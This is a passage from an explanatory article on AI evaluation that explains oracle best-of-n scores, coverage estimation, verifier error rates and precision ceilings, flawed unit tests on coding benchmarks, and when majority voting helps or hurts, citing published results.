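# Oracle best-of-n scores and what people can actually get from an AI model

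## What a best-of-n score measures and what it assumes

Best-of-n scoring measures what an AI model can do when it gets several tries at the same task. The evaluator has the model produce n separate answers, marks each one against an answer key, and counts the task as solved if any of them is right. Repeated tries help because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question asked twice may get a wrong answer and then a right one. Researchers report such scores for mathematics and programming, and AI developers and government institutes report them when they test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A model's best-of-n score is usually well above its score on a single try. But someone without the answer key still has to work out which of the n answers to use.

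### One task, many attempts

Suppose a model writes twelve programs for one task, and three of them work. Each complete answer or run is an *attempt* (many papers use the term "sample"). Three numbers describe how well the model is doing.

*Single-attempt accuracy*, written p or pass@1, is the chance that one attempt is correct. Here the best estimate is 3 in 12, or 0.25. *Coverage*, written pass@n, is the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct. For five attempts at this task, it is about 0.84. *Selected accuracy* is the chance that the attempt somebody uses is correct. It depends on the *verifier*, which is whatever accepts, rejects or ranks attempts without the answer key, such as a test, a vote among the attempts, another model or a human reader. A user who picks one of five programs blindly has a selected accuracy of 0.25, the same as single-attempt accuracy. A user who judges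 code fairly well might get to 0.50.

An *oracle* is an imaginary chooser who has the answer key and picks a correct attempt whenever there is one. Oracle best-of-n is the score with that chooser, so it equals coverage by definition. The *verifier gap* is coverage minus selected accuracy for the same task, attempts and verifier. For the user with the fairly good eye, the gap is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34.

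The verifier gap, the difference between the oracle score and the score a verifier achieves by choosing among the same answers, depends on the verifier as much as on the model. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) had Qwen3.6-35B write five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then changed only the way of choosing among them. The first program was correct for 72.33% of problems, and at least one of the five was correct for 84.07%, which is the oracle score. Choosing with the public tests that come with the problems gave 80.47%, a verifier gap of 3.6 points. Choosing with model-written tests gave 75.03%, a gap of 9 points. The public tests agreed with the official marking on 93% of the programs and the model-written tests on 53%, which explains much of the difference.

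The verifier gap has several names, and one of them is also used for a different quantity. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call it the "identifiability gap". Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call it the "generation-verification gap" and define it as coverage minus the success rate of the chosen answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same term for the amount by which selected accuracy exceeds single-attempt accuracy, so a large gap there is a good sign about the verifier, whereas under Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues' definition it is a bad one.

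### Estimating coverage from recorded attempts

It is better to measure coverage at five by recording more than five attempts per task and calculating the chance that a random five of them would include a success. Drawing only five attempts and noting whether any succeeded yields one yes or no per task, which is a very noisy measurement.

With twelve recorded attempts, three of them correct, there are 792 ways to pick five. To miss every correct attempt, all five must come from the nine wrong ones, and there are 126 ways to do that. The chance of a miss is 126/792, or 0.16, so coverage at five is 0.84. In general, for m recorded attempts of which c are correct,

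pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and k is the number of attempts whose coverage the evaluator wants. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator computes this for each task and averages the results.

Substituting the estimate p = 0.25 directly into the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.25)^5 = 0.76, noticeably lower than the result from the estimator above. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced that estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this shortcut is biased. They recorded 200 attempts per task and reported coverage for up to 100. Tests of agents, models that act through tools over many steps, often use fewer attempts. For example, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, recorded 12 runs for each hacking challenge.

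Failing all twelve attempts is weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. If none of the twelve is correct, the estimator returns zero for every k up to twelve. But a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all twelve more than half the time, and it would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

The first well-known use of the measure was in code generation. Chen and colleagues took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and applied it to Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, on 164 short programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests, which were about eight small automatic checks. They acknowledged that the score assumes the best of k attempts is "picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". One version of the model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt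 and 77.5% with a hundred. They suggested that a simple ranking rule might pick out the good programs without running them all. When they chose the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, a rough measure of its confidence in the text, they got 44.5%, which left a verifier gap of 33 points below the score for a hundred attempts.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that coverage kept rising as they increased the number of attempts per problem from one to 10,000. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to repair real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Brown and colleagues count such gains as real improvements in performance when answers can be checked automatically, as with formal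 proofs. When they can't, they treat coverage as an upper bound on what a user could get.

### Why average accuracy misleads

If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Applying this formula to a benchmark's average score can give a badly wrong estimate of coverage, because tasks differ in difficulty and the average doesn't show by how much.

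Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from data that Brown and colleagues released. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves 27% of problems per attempt on a set of 128 from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, all ten attempts at a problem would fail only 4% of the time, and coverage would be 96%. Coverage calculated from the measured success rates is 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, which alone limits coverage at ten attempts to about 66%. Nearly all its successes come from the other 84 problems, where it averages around 41% per attempt.

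Bay and Yearick prove that the error always runs in this direction. For any n above one, coverage falls below 1 − (1 − p)^n whenever success rates vary between tasks, where p is now the average rate. This happens because a second correct attempt on an easy task adds nothing to coverage, while the hard task still has none. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a single-attempt accuracy of 0.5, but after ten tries model A has covered 99.9% of the problems and model B is still at 50%.

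Unequal difficulty also explains why coverage on a benchmark climbs so slowly. On any one task that the model can sometimes solve, each further attempt cuts the chance that every attempt fails by a constant factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers repeat to try to get past a model's safeguards. But as n grows, a few tasks with tiny success rates account for almost all the remaining failures, so the average failure rate across tasks shrinks only as a power of n.

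If every task had a 27% success rate, two or three more attempts would halve the failure rate at any point. But if failures shrink as one over the square root of n, each halving takes four times as many attempts. An evaluator therefore needs the success rate for each task to predict the effect of heavy retrying. Problems that a model almost never solves in one attempt can still be solved with enough attempts. With 10,000 attempts, the same Llama model reached 98.4% coverage on MATH, producing at least one correct final answer for all but two of the 128 problems.

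### Guessing with an answer key

A correct answer that turns up once in several thousand attempts may reflect ability or luck, and an oracle best-of-n score counts both the same way. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that has no knowledge of the material and picks at random has a single-attempt accuracy of 25%. The chance that ten guesses all miss is 0.75^10, or about 6%, so its oracle best-of-10 score is about 94%, with all the knowledge coming from the answer key.

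Guessing can raise a best-of-n score even when the model doesn't see the answer options. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, its coverage reached 100%. Picking uniformly at random from 30 values would reach 97% coverage in 100 attempts, so the perfect score is very weak evidence that the model understands probability.

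The same doubt applies to some of the striking results from 2024. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, rose from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. They marked only the final answer. On competitive programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever produce a working program, every model in the Pythia family scored zero after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. They may well be right, but we would also expect this pattern if a good part of the mathematics score came from guessing.

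Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. They show that ordinary coverage is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. As the number of attempts k grows, the weight concentrates near τ = 0, so at large k a problem with almost any nonzero success rate counts in full. On average across five kinds of mathematics problem, their untuned model got at least a fifth of its attempts right on 14.9% of problems, and at least four fifths right on only 1.1%.

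A threshold like this guards well against luck, but it can also exclude real ability. For example, a program that breaks into a computer once in two hundred runs has not picked its method from a list of 30. Guessing can also be useful to the person doing it. Someone facing a lock with four possible codes can try them all and get in, but they don't need the model to do that, so the success should not count as the model's contribution.

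Noise can produce a similar illusion when the oracle chooses among models instead of attempts. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained the same model five times with different random seeds and let an oracle pick the best of the five for each geometry problem. With success on at least a tenth of attempts as the bar, the oracle seemed to beat the best single version by 11.3 percentage points. When they shuffled the recorded successes at random among the five versions, an apparent advantage of 9.6 points remained. Most of the supposed specialisation was the ordinary result of picking the highest of several noisy numbers. (They use "coverage" for the share of problems above such a bar, a second meaning of the word.)

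### How much of the gain a verifier recovers

The verifier gap is an absolute number of points, and it is hard to compare across tasks where repeated attempts help a great deal and tasks where they help very little. *Gap recovery* puts the result on a common scale:

gap recovery = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1).

Gap recovery is the actual verifier's gain from the extra attempts divided by the gain an oracle would get, so it is 0% for blind picking and 100% for an oracle. In the opening example, single-attempt accuracy is 0.25, coverage at five attempts is 0.84, and the user who judges answers fairly well reaches 0.50. That user's gap recovery is (0.50 − 0.25)/(0.84 − 0.25), or 42%.

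*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratio formally and reports a high value. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of tasks in one attempt and 79.0% in at least one of eight attempts. When AI judges chose a repair for each task, by first criticising the proposed repairs and then comparing them in pairs, the chosen repair was correct 76.4% of the time. The table also includes the results from Chen and colleagues and from Hu.

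| Tasks and number of attempts | Verifier | pass@1 | Selected accuracy | Coverage | Verifier gap (points) | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 100 | Model's own log-probability | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 33.0 | 17% |
| LiveCodeBench, 5 | Model-written tests | 72.3% | 75.0% | 84.1% | 9.0 | 23% |
| LiveCodeBench, 5 | Public tests | 72.3% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 3.6 | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 8 | AI judges | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 2.6 | 78% |

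The rows differ in model, task and number of attempts, so only the two LiveCodeBench rows allow a clean comparison of verifiers. A high percentage can also correspond to a small gain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Hu found that five attempts usually gave five identical answers, and an oracle could add only 3 points to the first attempt. Gap recovery can also be negative. An AI judge choosing among those answers lost 1.7 points because it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. A figure measured at eight attempts may not hold at eight hundred, because a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers faces a limit, the precision ceiling, however many attempts the model makes.

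Safety evaluators look for a model's maximum performance because a model can have a dangerous capability and still score low on average. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes such tests as checking whether a model has a particular dangerous capability at all. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker may also be able to retry and to improve the system between tries. Evaluators therefore allow the model repeated attempts (between 10 and 30 in three published tests from 2024 and 2025).

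## How a verifier's mistakes limit the gain from more attempts

A user without the answer key gains less from extra attempts than coverage suggests, because each extra attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the loss depends on the number of attempts n, the model's single-attempt accuracy p, the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts (the *true acceptance rate*, t), and the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts (the *false acceptance rate*, f).

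### The success formula

Suppose a user generates n attempts, runs the verifier on each, and picks at random among those that pass. If none pass, the user has no answer, which counts as a failure.

The chance that an attempt is correct and passes is a = tp. The chance that it is wrong and passes is f(1 − p). Adding these gives the chance that any one attempt passes:

s = a + f(1 − p).

All n attempts fail to pass with probability (1 − s)^n, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Whichever passing attempt the user picks, it is correct with probability a/s. Selected accuracy is the product:

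S_n = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

Selected accuracy is the chance that at least one attempt passes times the chance that a passing attempt is right. Only the first factor depends on n. It approaches 1 as n grows, so selected accuracy approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*.

On a hard task with p = 0.05, a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 judges nine attempts in ten correctly. Fifty attempts will include, on average, 2.5 correct ones and 47.5 wrong ones. The verifier passes 2.25 of the correct attempts and 4.75 of the wrong ones, so the user chooses among about seven attempts, about a third of them correct. Coverage is 92% and selected accuracy is 32%, a verifier gap of 60 points.

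| Attempts | Coverage | Selected accuracy, f = 0.1 | Selected accuracy, f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% | 89% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 32% | 98% |

With f = 0.1, going from 50 attempts to 200 gains nothing. With f = 0.001, the same user gets most of what an oracle would get. (The limit binds someone who must commit to one passing attempt. Someone who can try all seven out in the world is in a better position.)

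Rejecting correct attempts does much less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the user can make up for it with more attempts. If t falls from 0.9 to 0.45 while f stays at 0.001, selected accuracy at 50 attempts drops from 89% to 67%, but 200 attempts raise it to 95%.

Iyengar proves a more general version of the formula that allows for several models, and also shows that false acceptances lower selected accuracy by at most n times f, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong attempt. At f = 0.001 and n = 50, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. A trial with few attempts per problem can therefore make a fallible verifier look almost perfect.

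The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent. This is reasonable for a model that starts from scratch each time with the same prompt, but not for an agent that reads the error messages from its last try. Iyengar warns that near-identical answers may also bias the formula, especially at large n.

As with coverage, an evaluator should apply the formula to each task and then average. The value of f can vary enormously between tasks. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but accepted many for a few.

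Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach a similar plateau by a different route, treating selection as the problem of turning one probability distribution into another. (They use "coverage" for how far the selected answers may depart from the model's usual ones, which is not pass@n.)

### Verifiers that give scores

Many verifiers give each attempt a score instead of a verdict. The user can turn scores into verdicts by accepting every attempt that scores above a threshold. Each threshold has its own t and f. A low threshold might pass 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and a higher threshold might pass 50% and 1%.

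The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots all these pairs, with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis. At the top right corner, the threshold is so low that every attempt passes, and both rates are 1. At the origin, no attempt passes, and both rates are 0. Scores unrelated to correctness give a straight diagonal between these two points, because any threshold passes the same share of correct and wrong attempts. Useful scores give a curve that rises steeply from the origin and then flattens out along the top.

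The best point on the curve depends on how many attempts the user can make. Iyengar used a language model to score software repairs on SWE-bench Verified. With a single attempt, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs when there was no other attempt to use instead. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

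With unlimited attempts, the user can be as strict as they like, and only the part of the curve next to the origin matters. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that selected accuracy then approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p),

where m is the slope of the curve at the origin. The slope is the ratio between the share of correct attempts and the share of wrong attempts that get the very highest scores. In the worked case above, the verifier has only two possible scores, pass and fail, so m is t/f = 9 and the limit is 32% again. If some correct attempts score higher than any wrong attempt ever does, the curve starts partway up the vertical axis, and selected accuracy approaches 100%.

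The limit is the same whether the user takes the highest-scoring of n attempts or keeps generating until one passes a very high threshold. But for the same average number of attempts, the second method does at least as well if the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. This is equivalent to assuming that a higher score never makes an attempt less likely to be right, which sounds reasonable.

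Some scoring verifiers violate that condition, and then more attempts can lower accuracy. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where the scores of correct and wrong attempts each follow a bell curve. Average scores matter most when there are few attempts, but spread matters more as attempts increase, because the highest score then comes from the far end of one of the curves, and the wider curve reaches further. So if correct attempts score higher on average but the scores of wrong attempts are more spread out, the chance that the selected attempt is correct first rises and then falls towards zero. Suppose correct attempts score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 against 1.4 for wrong attempts. By the paper's rough formula, the highest-scoring wrong attempt matches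 the highest-scoring correct one at about 23 attempts.

### Why a few attempts don't predict many

The gain from a second attempt depends on the area under the verifier's whole ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one. At large n, the gain depends only on the part of the curve near the origin, where two verifiers with the same area can differ greatly.

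For example, verifier A, from the worked case, passes 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Verifier B gives a top score to 80% of correct attempts and the same low score to all other attempts, right or wrong. Both have an area of 0.9. If p is 0.05 and the user takes the highest-scoring attempt, breaking ties at random, both verifiers give a selected accuracy of 8.8% with two attempts. With three attempts, A gives 12.1% and B gives 12.4%, a difference that would take tens of thousands of tasks to detect. With fifty attempts, A gives 32% and B gives 87%.

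Dorner and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For a user who generates until something passes, results from few attempts determine the curve only where the threshold is lenient, and leave the part near the origin unknown. If the curve drops to zero before it reaches the origin, accuracy eventually falls to zero. If it stays level all the way to the vertical axis, accuracy approaches 100%. For best-of-n, each result depends on the entire curve, but they show that continuations of either kind can still match the early results arbitrarily closely. Assuming that the curve is concave rules out the fall to zero but doesn't give an upper limit on accuracy, so a verifier with mediocre early results may still turn out to be excellent.

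Their experiments used open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families both to write answers and to score them from 0 to 10. They generated 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and estimated the ROC curves. The curves closely predicted the accuracy of both selection methods. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n results up to three attempts and then diverged. Over the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few attempts but differed noticeably with more. On both GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, generating until an answer passed the threshold beat best-of-n with few attempts, but the advantage disappeared as attempts increased.

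The proof shows which outcomes early results can't rule out, but a forecast may still do fairly well in practice. Iyengar used 32 attempts per task to forecast results for up to 8,192 attempts, based on the model's success rates and the verifier's measured error rates. With a simulated verifier, the average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for extending the early trend. That test favors Iyengar's method because the simulation largely follows the forecasting model's own assumptions. With real tests on CodeContests, the average errors were much closer, at 2.1 and 2.8 points. For verifiers that pick the attempt with the top score, Iyengar's method did worse than extending the trend. Changing only the assumed shape of the most extreme scores turned an overestimate at 16 attempts into an underestimate of 7 points. This fits the theory, because the forecast depends on extreme scores, which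 are the rarest in a small sample.

### Unit tests that miss errors

A program can pass all of its unit tests and still be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this limits the gain from retrying. Their verifier was the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Their answer key was HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. The precision ceiling is the share of programs passing the original tests that also pass the larger test set.

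In one problem, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models had lower ceilings. Many had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of retrying against those tests would let them match it. Poor tests on some problems caused most of the difference. For 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

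In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, but used "false positive rate" to mean something different. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that pass. On the original HumanEval tests, f was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. The different definitions explain why this result at first looks like the opposite of Stroebl and colleagues' result.

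A stronger model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the verifier even when a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of its programs right, a strong one gets 90% right, and each writes 1,000 programs. The weak model writes 900 wrong programs, and about 14 of them pass along with its 100 correct ones, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model writes only 100 wrong programs, but 31 of them pass along with its 900 correct ones, so 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

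Iyengar found the same rise in f across ten models on MBPP+ and three on CodeContests. Only the CodeContests result uses new programs, so there is fairly little independent confirmation.

The reanalysis also showed that the effect is easier to fix for verifiers that give scores than for pass/fail tests, which have no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) gave to answers from two sizes of Llama-3.1 on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When the threshold was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers had scored higher in general, whether they were right or wrong.

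Incomplete tests are just as much of a problem on SWE-bench Verified as on HumanEval and MBPP, which are easy by current standards. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found that about one in five repairs by the 30 best agents that had counted as solved were wrong. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor overturned 26.8% of passing repairs by writing new tests to tell them apart from the official repair.

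But a repair that behaves differently from the official one isn't always wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 passing repairs. Running all of the developers' tests proved 68 of them (8%) wrong. Automatically generated tests flagged 260 as behaving differently from the official repair. When people examined 77 of the flagged repairs, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The share of passing repairs that are wrong is probably well above 8%, but nobody can give a precise figure while the intended behaviour is so often unclear.

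Incomplete tests also inflate coverage when a benchmark uses them as its answer key. Suppose a model can never solve a task, but 1% of its wrong attempts pass the tests. After a hundred attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one has passed and the task counts as solved. Some of the rise in coverage that Brown and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Lite may come from such false passes.

### When a wrong answer has a cost

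The success formula treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, but a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program that passed the HumanEval tests, a penalty between 0 and 8 to a wrong program that passed, and a reward of 0 if no program passed. They shuffled the 200 attempts at each problem a thousand times to see how the average reward changed with the number of attempts allowed.

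Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, so the user would do better not to ask the model at all.

Later attempts are riskier, even though the AI model starts afresh each time, because most easy tasks pass the tests early and leave mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance that an attempt is correct, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the chance of a correct pass is 56% and the chance of a false pass is 11%. If that attempt fails the tests, the task is probably hard, and the chances on the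 second attempt are 26% and 19%. By the third attempt, a false pass is more likely than a correct one, at 21% against 15%. A user who loses as much from a false pass as they gain from a correct one should therefore stop after two attempts. If they lose twice as much, they should stop after one.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics when human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. Of the passing solutions, 28% were wrong when the first pass came within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two AI judges also reported rising error rates for the same kind of solutions, but in most cases their rates were less than half those the experts found.

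The number of worthwhile attempts still depends a good deal on the model and the stakes. For the Code Llama and Command models, false passes grew only slowly as attempts increased, and when the penalty for a false pass was low, the best number of attempts was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate that penalty for any real use.

### How rare false acceptances must be

An obvious objection to all of this is that verifiers keep improving, so the ceiling should matter less and less. The success formula shows how much improvement is necessary. For the precision ceiling to reach a target c, the false acceptance rate must satisfy

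f ≤ tp(1 − c) / (c(1 − p)).

With t = 0.9, the highest tolerable values of f are:

| Single-attempt accuracy | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.0009% |

When p is small, a 90% ceiling requires f to be about a tenth of p. A verifier that wrongly passes one attempt in 200 is therefore good enough for tasks the model solves one time in twenty. For tasks the model solves one time in a thousand, the ceiling with the same verifier is 15%. Retrying raises coverage most on these rarely solved tasks, so the tasks where oracle scores are most impressive also need the most accurate verifiers.

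The objection is strongest where someone can replace a fallible check with an exact one. A program that checks formal proofs has f = 0, so selected accuracy keeps rising with coverage. *SWE-Proof* gives some evidence that this can extend to ordinary software. The auditor's extra tests cut the pass rate by 27.0 points when agents wrote their own specifications in structured English, but by only 0.1 points when they wrote formal specifications. Better models also help, because f doesn't need to be as low when p is higher.

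But better models also tend to raise f. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier without access to reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that weak models' errors are easier to spot because these models contradict themselves, while a strong model that makes an early mistake usually carries it through consistently and reaches a plausible solution.

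Adding checks of the same kind helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Three independent checks with f = 0.1 would together pass one wrong attempt in a thousand. But *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that checks with shared blind spots can all pass the same wrong attempts. If 1% of wrong attempts fool every check, no number of checks will bring the combined f below 0.01.

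Showing that f is small enough is also hard. To be 95% confident that f is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need to see the verifier reject about 3,000 wrong attempts without accepting any. For tasks that a model solves one time in a thousand, the evaluator would need about 30,000 such rejections to show that f is low enough for a 90% ceiling. The wrong attempts have to come from the model being evaluated, because a verifier that reliably rejects other models' mistakes may accept many of this one's. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the measurement for each new model.

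## Majority vote: choosing the most common answer

A user with no tests, second model or answer key can still compare a model's attempts with one another. In a *majority vote*, also known as *self-consistency*, the user collects n attempts at a question, takes the final answer from each, and picks the most common one. Despite the name, the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

Voting only works if a simple rule can determine whether two answers are the same. Numbers and option letters are easy to compare, but if one attempt ends in 1/2 and another in 0.5, a rule that compares text will split their votes. On hard MATH problems, Hu found that grouping answers by mathematical equivalence beat ordinary voting by 4.7 points.

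Majority vote picks the correct answer only if it appears more often than every wrong one. On hard questions, a wrong answer is often the most common, and then more attempts make the vote more likely to choose it.

### Why more votes can lower accuracy

Suppose the right answer to a question appears in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%. The other 30% are scattered over answers that hardly ever repeat. Single-attempt accuracy is 30%. Coverage is 97% with ten attempts and tends to 100% as attempts increase. But the shares of the two leading answers also settle near 30% and 40%, so the wrong answer almost always gets the most votes. A vote picks the right answer about 11% of the time with 100 attempts and less than 1% of the time with 400, and its accuracy tends to 0%. If the two shares were swapped, the vote's accuracy would tend to 100%.

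As the number of attempts grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems where the correct answer is the model's most common one, while coverage approaches the share where the model ever produces the correct answer. More attempts cannot close the gap between those two shares.

The standard example is a 2024 test in which Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model now well out of date, up to 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. They also tried choosing an answer by majority vote, with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy. Iyengar reanalysed the same attempts and puts the plain majority vote near 43%. A single attempt succeeds 27% of the time, so voting helped, but it achieved only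 about 22% of the oracle's gain over a single attempt.

A majority vote also uses only the final answers. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found that over 90% of it was sound. On the problems that the model rarely solved, 11 of the 15 solutions they read were sound. So the reasoning could help a verifier recognize the right answer even when it is rare.

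### Evidence from hard science questions

Voting can lower accuracy on most of the questions in a test and still raise the average score. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 attempts at each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A 64-attempt vote had lower expected accuracy than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and registered it before testing it on the other 151, where it held up.

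Average accuracy nevertheless rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 15 points on a question the model gets right 15% of the time, but it can raise accuracy by up to 40 points on one the model gets right 60% of the time. Someone who uses majority voting on every question therefore gets slightly more right overall, even though voting lowers their chance of a correct answer on more of these questions than it raises. The Qwen result is stronger evidence because Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

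Even large majorities were often wrong. When at least three quarters of Qwen's attempts agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its attempts were most divided. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least 75% of eight attempts agree and otherwise votes over 64. This rule used fewer attempts than always voting over 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points.

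Neither model was trained to reason at length, but most current models are. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Each model made eight attempts at every question in five benchmarks. For both models on all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. This is bad for voting because matching wrong answers can outvote the right one.

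But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and across the eight models that Althoubi compared on MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the single-attempt errors with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident attempts, but no weighted vote did significantly better than a plain one in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

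The strongest models can repeat their mistakes too. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten of a set of financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of their errors were on questions where the model gave highly consistent answers however the question was worded.

One possible remedy is to take a majority vote over one answer from each of several independently trained models, as in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have low success rates on mostly the same MATH problems (the correlation across problems is 0.80). The right answer could still win if models that fail on the same problem gave different wrong answers, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as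 they would have by chance.

### When the attempts all agree

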